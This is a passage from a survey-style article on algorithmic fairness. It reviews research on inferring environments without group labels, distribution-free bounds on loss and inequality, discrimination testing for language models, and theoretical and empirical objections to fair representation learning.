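The first step exploits an ordinary classifier's reliance on shortcuts. In the Waterbirds data, for instance, most photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. The search put most of the pictures with matching bird and background in one environment and most of the mismatched ones in the other. Because the background predicts the type of bird in the first environment but is misleading in the second, a model that must work in both has to use the bird itself.

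The table compares accuracy on test data. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it gives the lowest accuracy on any group. The other two rows give overall accuracy on tasks where correlations in the training data reverse in the test data. One is a digit-recognition task in which colour is correlated with the label, and the other is a version of the Adult income data in which race and sex are correlated with income.

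| Dataset | Ordinary training | Environment inference | Training with known groups or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Altered Adult data | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

Inferred environments even beat the hand-made ones on the digits, where random label errors cap the achievable accuracy at 75%. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also found that inferred environments can improve on hand-made ones, though on the same kind of coloured digits. The CivilComments result still required group labels for part of the data, because the researchers tuned every method's settings using accuracy on the worst group in the validation data.

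A more basic weakness appears when the misleading feature predicts the label less well than the real one. In the standard digit task, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts them less well than colour during training. The ordinary classifier therefore learns colour, and the search for environments exposes its reliance on colour. When Creager and his co-authors reduced the label errors below 10%, shape became the better predictor and the ordinary classifier learned it. Environment inference then failed, while ordinary training did well. With between 10% and 20% of labels wrong, environment inference beat ordinary training but did not beat the hand-made environments.

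Replacing the ordinary classifier with one hand-coded to use colour fixed the problem at every error rate. But that requires knowing in advance which feature is misleading, and a lender without group labels may not know whether its classifier relies on race or on something legitimate.

### When fairness needs measuring

A representation can be fair on the training data and still serve some people badly in use. Researchers at Columbia turned to checking finished models of any design. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) starts from the loss for each person, a number that measures how bad the model's prediction is. Most earlier guarantees covered the average loss, which can be low even when the model makes very large errors for a minority of people.

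They bound a whole family of measures of the form

R = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) · F⁻¹(p) dp

Here F⁻¹(p) is the loss that a share p of people do not exceed, and ψ sets how much each part of the population counts. R is the average loss if ψ is 1 everywhere, and the average loss of the worst-off tenth if ψ is 10 for p above 0.9 and 0 elsewhere.

The procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on a validation sample and sort the losses from smallest to largest.
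2. For each sorted loss, compute a cautious lower limit on the share of the whole population whose loss is no larger. A statistical test sets these limits so that all of them hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. Join the limits into a worst-case loss distribution and calculate R from it.

With at least the chosen probability, the true values of all such measures lie at or below their calculated bounds. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss distribution or how the model works. A regulator could check the average loss first and the loss among the worst-off tenth later, using the same calculation. The sample must come from the population on which the model will be used, so the guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift.

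When Snell and colleagues chose a model version for its average loss in a test on recognizing objects in photographs, that loss was 0.048. When they instead chose a version to protect the worst-off tail, the average loss in that tail was still 0.207. The best guarantee they could give for it was an upper bound of 0.419, which held but was about twice the actual loss. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) criticizes the 2022 approach more generally for often overestimating risk. An overcautious bound can lead a hospital to reject a model that would have met its standard.

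None of these measures directly expresses inequality. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, extended the guarantees to measures that do, including the gap between two groups' median losses and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income. For losses, the Gini coefficient is

G = E|X − X′| / (2 · E[X])

where X and X′ are the losses of two people drawn at random. It is 0 when everyone has the same loss. Since the average loss is in the denominator, an upper limit on G requires a lower limit on losses as well as an upper one. Deng and colleagues therefore bound the loss distribution from both sides. They also search for the limits that give the tightest result for the measure of interest.

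On the toxic-comment data, they took 100 comments from each of four groups defined by race and sex. Their method guaranteed that the largest difference between group medians was at most 0.016, compared with 0.075 under the 2022 bound. The observed difference was 0.00004.

The Gini coefficient needs no group labels, so it is useful where nobody has recorded race or sex. But it can't show who bears the losses, and a model that fails everyone equally gets a perfect score. Deng and colleagues deal with the second problem by minimizing a combination of the Gini coefficient and the average loss. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) extended both lines of work to language models by applying the 2022 bounds to choosing prompts.

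### Language models

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), Zollo, Rajaneesh and three colleagues, including Zemel, argue that common fairness tests miss the discrimination that regulators want to prevent. This is because a language model that summarizes a job application produces text and someone else makes the decision, whereas anyone can count a loan classifier's approvals and rejections by group.

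Their first experiment used 250 invented résumés for a social work job. They made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address that suggested a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small language models summarized the résumés. On ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, each model's scores were almost equal across the groups, with differences within 0.02. The researchers then had another language model play a hiring manager who read only the summaries. With summaries from Llama-2-7B, which had the best ROUGE score, white applicants got interviews at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. With Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2%.

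The bias seems to have come mostly from the summaries. When Llama-2-7B summarized résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the simulated manager was much less biased. Comparing the summaries' length, tone and mentions of relevant qualities would have revealed the problem.

Three more experiments show how easily a test can give the wrong answer:

- Seven language models each wrote 1,000 questions designed to provoke offensive replies about women from four chatbots. Across all the results, Llama3-8B looked the worst. A tester who used only the questions from Mistral-7B would have concluded that it was the best.
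- Gemma-2-9B looked less prone to offensive replies about gay people than Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first. After several exchanges about mathematics or health, it looked worse.
- An image generator produced pictures of women from four ethnic groups. At a low setting of a control that users can adjust, a classifier gave all four groups similar scores for sexualized content. At higher settings, the score for Latina women rose sharply and the others barely moved.

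A company could, deliberately or not, report whichever test makes its model look fairest. The hiring manager was simulated and the models are now old and small, so the particular rankings matter little, but the argument that a fairness test must resemble actual use doesn't depend on them.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reduce bias as well as detect it. Language models often decide more accurately when they write out their reasoning many times and take the majority answer, but stereotypes can enter the reasoning and still affect that answer. Zemel and his co-authors trained a small second model to score each step of the reasoning for fairness.

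For training data, they took 4,395 questions from a benchmark meant to elicit stereotyped answers. Four Llama models produced 255,000 reasoning steps, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of them as biased. On a small sample, its labels matched those of three of the paper's authors 75% of the time, while the three agreed with each other 88% of the time.

To make a decision, the main model writes 32 chains of reasoning. Each chain k gets a fairness score r_k, the average over its steps, and its vote has a weight proportional to

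exp(r_k / τ)

The smaller the number τ, the more fairness counts. In the paper's example, one chain labels a defendant low-risk based on his record and scores 0.931, while another cites his race, labels him high-risk and scores 0.699. With τ at 0.2, the first vote counts about 3.2 times as much as the second. With τ at 0.01, the second vote would count for practically nothing, while a very large τ gives a plain majority vote.

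The same scoring model worked on three tasks it had not been trained on. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25–75% with no loss of accuracy. In judging toxic comments, gaps related to religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%, and in guessing occupations from biographies, gender gaps shrank by more than 20%. Earlier work had also aimed for this kind of reuse, but here no theorem like LAFTR's supports it, and a lot of unfairness can remain. For comments about religion, the equalized-odds gap began above 60 percentage points and fell by a little over ten.

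The scoring model also sometimes penalizes the wrong reasoning. In one COMPAS case, a reasoning chain that mentioned a racial stereotype but didn't base the decision on it scored 0.7443, while a chain that did scored 0.7450. Hall and colleagues suspect the training labels are the cause, because GPT-4o-mini tended to label any mention of a link between race and crime as biased, whether or not the decision relied on it.

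## Objections to fair representations, and the replies

The 2013 promise that a data owner can clean the data once and then let anyone use them depends on three conditions, all of which critics have challenged. The representation Z must really hide the sensitive attribute A. The protection must last when vendors use Z for new tasks and populations. And the gain in fairness must be worth the accuracy lost by removing group information.

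### Recovering the hidden attribute

Researchers usually check whether Z hides A by training a few classifiers to guess A from Z. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024). They trained eight methods on six datasets at fairness weights from zero to the maximum, which took about 225,000 model fits. They then used another 110,000 fits to try to recover A with automated machine learning software, which searches through many kinds of classifiers and settings for the best one.

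The eight methods made about equally fair decisions, but their representations differed in how well they hid A. Four of the methods, including the 2015 variational fair autoencoder, either add random noise or quantize Z, which means rounding it to a few allowed values. These hid A almost completely at high fairness weights. The other four, including the 2013 prototype method and an adversarial classifier similar to LAFTR, always turn the same person into the same finely graded numbers. The software could guess A from those numbers well above chance at many or all weights.

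Cerrato and colleagues tested the 2013 method using the version in the AIF360 software library, which returns the same continuous numbers every time, but they read the original paper as describing a random assignment to prototypes. A vendor would learn much less from one randomly drawn prototype per person than from all the probabilities.

Fair decisions are poor evidence that Z contains no information about A, as the LAFTR experiments had already suggested. On the COMPAS data, the adversarial classifier made fair decisions, but race could still be predicted from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues suggest this happens because, when the label is correlated with A, a classifier that predicts the label badly will also treat the groups roughly equally.

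They also offer a theorem to explain the leaks. Suppose that every layer of a network is one-to-one, so two different inputs never produce the same output. Then no two people with different data share the same Z, and Z contains exactly as much information about A as the original data X did:

I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

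The condition that a layer be one-to-one is stronger than it looks. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed curve. Cerrato and colleagues treat the whole layer as one-to-one whenever the curve is, even if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. But a layer that simply adds income and savings gives the same output for a person with income 3 and savings 1 as for a person with income 1 and savings 3, and a layer that gives a feature zero weight erases it. Almost any weights will keep everyone in a finite dataset distinct. With weights of 1 and 1.001, for example, the two people get 4.001 and 4.003. But a difference in the third decimal place is unlikely to help anyone guess the group of a new applicant. Cerrato and colleagues also note that computers round numbers and that information can be present without a classifier being able to extract it.

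The experiments are more damaging than the theorem because the adversarial classifier leaked even when it used ReLU. The theorem does not cover ReLU, since that function turns every negative number into zero.

The best reply is to limit what Z can express. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, use a decision tree to sort people into a small number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same Z. The cells resemble the 2013 prototypes, except that each person belongs to exactly one. With so few possible values, the data owner does not have to train an adversary and hope that it is strong enough. The best adversary simply names, for each cell, the group whose members are more likely to land there. The rest is statistics:

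1. Count how many people from each group in a sample land in each cell.
2. Use confidence intervals to calculate an upper limit S on the best adversary's accuracy in the whole population, averaged over the two groups.
3. Report 2S − 1 as the largest demographic parity gap that any classifier built on Z can have.

If S is 0.55, for example, no vendor can create a gap of more than 10 percentage points. The guarantee holds with high probability and requires no assumptions about the vendor's model or the shape of the data. LAFTR's theorem gives the same kind of limit, but it depends on a best adversary that nobody could compute. On several real datasets, some of FARE's guaranteed limits were lower than the gaps measured for earlier methods without guarantees. Later work on such guarantees includes *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*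 (2025). FARE's certificate, however, covers only the population the sample came from.

### New tasks and new populations

Suppose Z is a single bit that equals 1 for half of each group in the training data. A lender who approves everyone with Z = 1 satisfies demographic parity. A second lender opens a branch in another city, where Z equals 1 for 80% of applicants from one group and 30% from the other. The same encoder and approval rule now produce a gap of 50 percentage points in approval rates.

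Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that this can happen to every useful representation. Any decision rule that does not give everyone the same answer must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population made up of only those people, the gap is 100 points. A representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population only if it is constant and therefore useless.

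They illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other. This example is misleading, because a change in the sizes of the groups does no harm by itself; the mix of people within a group has to change. If Z still equals 1 for half of each group, the branch still approves half of each.

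Lechner and colleagues prove an impossibility result for equalized odds that holds even if the population stays the same. If two tasks are neither identical nor exact opposites, and base rates differ between the groups in at least one of them, no representation can both allow perfect predictions on the two tasks and guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both.

To see why, suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan, and that repayment is unrelated to car accidents within each group. Suppose also that Z allows perfect predictions of both repayment and accidents. An insurer could use Z to refuse everyone who would default on a loan. Among people who will never have an accident, it would then turn away 40% of the first group and 60% of the second. Any Z that lets a bank predict repayment also lets an insurer do this.

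An honest insurer would use the representation Z to predict accidents, and perfect predictions always satisfy equalized odds. So the theorem is about vendors who misuse Z, but fair representations were supposed to stop those vendors.

Vendors may also have data of their own. Lechner and colleagues construct two features that are each perfectly fair alone but together reveal everyone's group, because they agree for every member of one group and differ for every member of the other. A vendor who already has one of these features could infer everyone's group from a Z that consists of the other, and no test of Z alone would detect the risk.

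Lechner and colleagues say their results answer "no" to two questions that the Flexibly Fair VAE paper left open. Creager, who led that paper, accepts in the 2023 thesis that fair representations are vulnerable to worst-case shifts but adds that such counterexamples "may be unrealistic". One example in the thesis is a shift that completely reverses which group's data are associated with loan approval. Even so, Creager recommends deploying fair representations only "with extreme care", perhaps after working out which shifts are likely or auditing the system for attacks such as poisoned training data.

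The one-bit example requires only a different mix of applicants, not a reversal. It also shows that small shifts do limited damage. If Z equals 1 for 52% of one group and 47% of the other at the new branch, no rule based on Z can create a gap of more than 5 points. A data owner who knows roughly how much populations vary can still promise a limit on the gap, though this is weaker than the promise in the 2013 paper.

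Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, give a more positive answer on new tasks. They consider seven measures of group unfairness, including the gaps behind demographic parity and equalized odds, and describe Z by two numbers:

- α is small if even the best classifier can barely guess A from Z.
- β is small if the best classifier can predict the new task's label Y from Z almost perfectly.

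They prove that each of the seven measures is at most

C · max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups. If Z separates repayers from defaulters almost perfectly and both groups are spread over Z in nearly the same way, then repayers from the two groups must also look nearly alike, and so must defaulters. When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero, so the guarantee is only approximate.

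It also provides little information about tasks that Z predicts badly. Shen and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because people are unlikely to deploy inaccurate predictors. That is plausible for an honest lender, but a hostile lender does not need an accurate predictor. They also assume no distribution shift, so the second lender's problem remains.

### What parity costs

Even a Z that works as intended forces some errors when base rates differ. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan, and a lender must approve the same share of both. The table shows the smallest possible error rates.

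| Share approved in each group | Error in first group | Error in second group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that difference. High overall accuracy can hide these errors. If the second group makes up 5% of applicants and the lender approves 60% of everyone, the overall error rate can be as low as 1.5%, but every error is a loan to a member of the small group who will default.

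The bound applies to every predictor that satisfies parity, whether or not it uses a fair representation. A fair representation imposes the bound on every vendor. Relaxing parity lowers the bound by the size of the gap allowed, so if the lender may have a gap of 10 points, the minimum sum in the example falls from 30% to 20%. Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups, a fair representation brings their error rates close together. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) pursues equal error rates, called accuracy parity, which a perfect predictor can satisfy even when base rates differ.

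Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether the method can ever improve accuracy, which matters most in medicine. They divide a medical image into features caused by the disease and features caused by group membership, such as a skin lesion and the color of the skin around it. They call a dataset biased if the group features help to predict the label even when the disease features are known. Their argument against using fair representations on the same kind of data as in training is short:

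1. The method can only remove something if an ordinary model would have used the group features. An ordinary model uses them only if the training data are biased.
2. Removing the group features is harmless only if they don't help on the test data, which means that the test data must be unbiased.
3. If the training and test data come from the same population, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

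The first step assumes an ideal ordinary model that ignores everything irrelevant, which real models may not do. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports experiments in which every ordinary model encoded group information more strongly than accurate prediction required, so some of it could be removed without harm. But the paper also argues against removing all of it, because complete removal conflicts with most popular fairness criteria when the label depends on the group. It recommends keeping the smallest amount needed for accurate and fair prediction, and suggests that earlier methods may have helped partly because they failed to remove everything.

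Jones and colleagues tested their argument in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, covering 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When the training and test data came from the same population, the adversarial method never clearly beat ordinary training for either group. They then biased one group's training data by corrupting images so that the disease looked different, dropping patients so that its frequency changed, or corrupting the labels. They tested the resulting models on unaltered data.

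The adversarial method helped the disadvantaged group only when the disease looked different in the two groups and the attribute was easy to detect in the images. When the attribute was hard to detect, the method made predictions substantially worse for both groups, probably because the features that reveal the group are then entangled with those that reveal the disease.

How easily a model can detect group membership varies a lot. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, measured this by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. AUC was 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs, not far above the 0.5 of guessing, and 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. They also mislabelled a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy and trained ordinary models on the result. Accuracy fell significantly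 only where AUC was about 0.9 or higher. A model that cannot tell the groups apart cannot learn a separate, wrong rule for one of them, so a fair representation has less to repair.

The researchers injected these biases themselves, so the results may not hold for the biases in real hospital data. Testing on real bias would require a biased training set and an unbiased test set, but anyone who had unbiased data could train on them instead.

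Jones and colleagues themselves give the main reply, that the method was meant to enforce demographic parity, not to raise accuracy. This defense is good in lending or advertising, where a regulator may decide that equal access is worth some errors, but weak in diagnosis, where patients gain nothing from equal rates of positive results if the disease is really more common in one group. The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the labels being right. If doctors have missed a disease in one group for years, a model whose predictions differ from their records may be the better one. Jones and Glocker conclude that every method for reducing bias relies on a judgement about which differences between groups are legitimate, and that no dataset can supply that judgement.

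### The need for group labels

Nearly all of these methods, and the tests of them, require data on who belongs to which group. Creager calls this reliance "somewhat onerous" and sees it as an obstacle to using fair representations with large pretrained models. Developers train these models on huge collections of web data, and labelling everyone in that data by sex, race and age is impractical. Without such labels, autoencoders similar to the Flexibly Fair VAE are poor at separating strongly correlated features.

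Creager suggests correcting a model after pretraining, perhaps with human feedback, but warns that a correction can improve a representation's fairness scores and still leave unequal performance in later tasks. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) shows some of the difficulties of correction, using chest X-ray models. The researchers left the pretrained models unchanged and used a linear method to remove group information from their output, but nonlinear classifiers could still recover some of it. Labels were a problem even in this small setting, because one of the two public datasets had no race labels and the other included Hispanic ethnicity in its race categories.

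*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys the growing literature on fairness with missing or partial labels. Environment inference is one way around this problem, but it is designed for a different definition of fairness. Kenfack and colleagues have built a fair tabular model that is closer to the original idea. They also propose using its encoder to produce fair representations, on which others can train ordinary models such as logistic regressions and random forests. But training the encoder depends on treating random table columns as sensitive attributes, and photographs and web text have no such columns.
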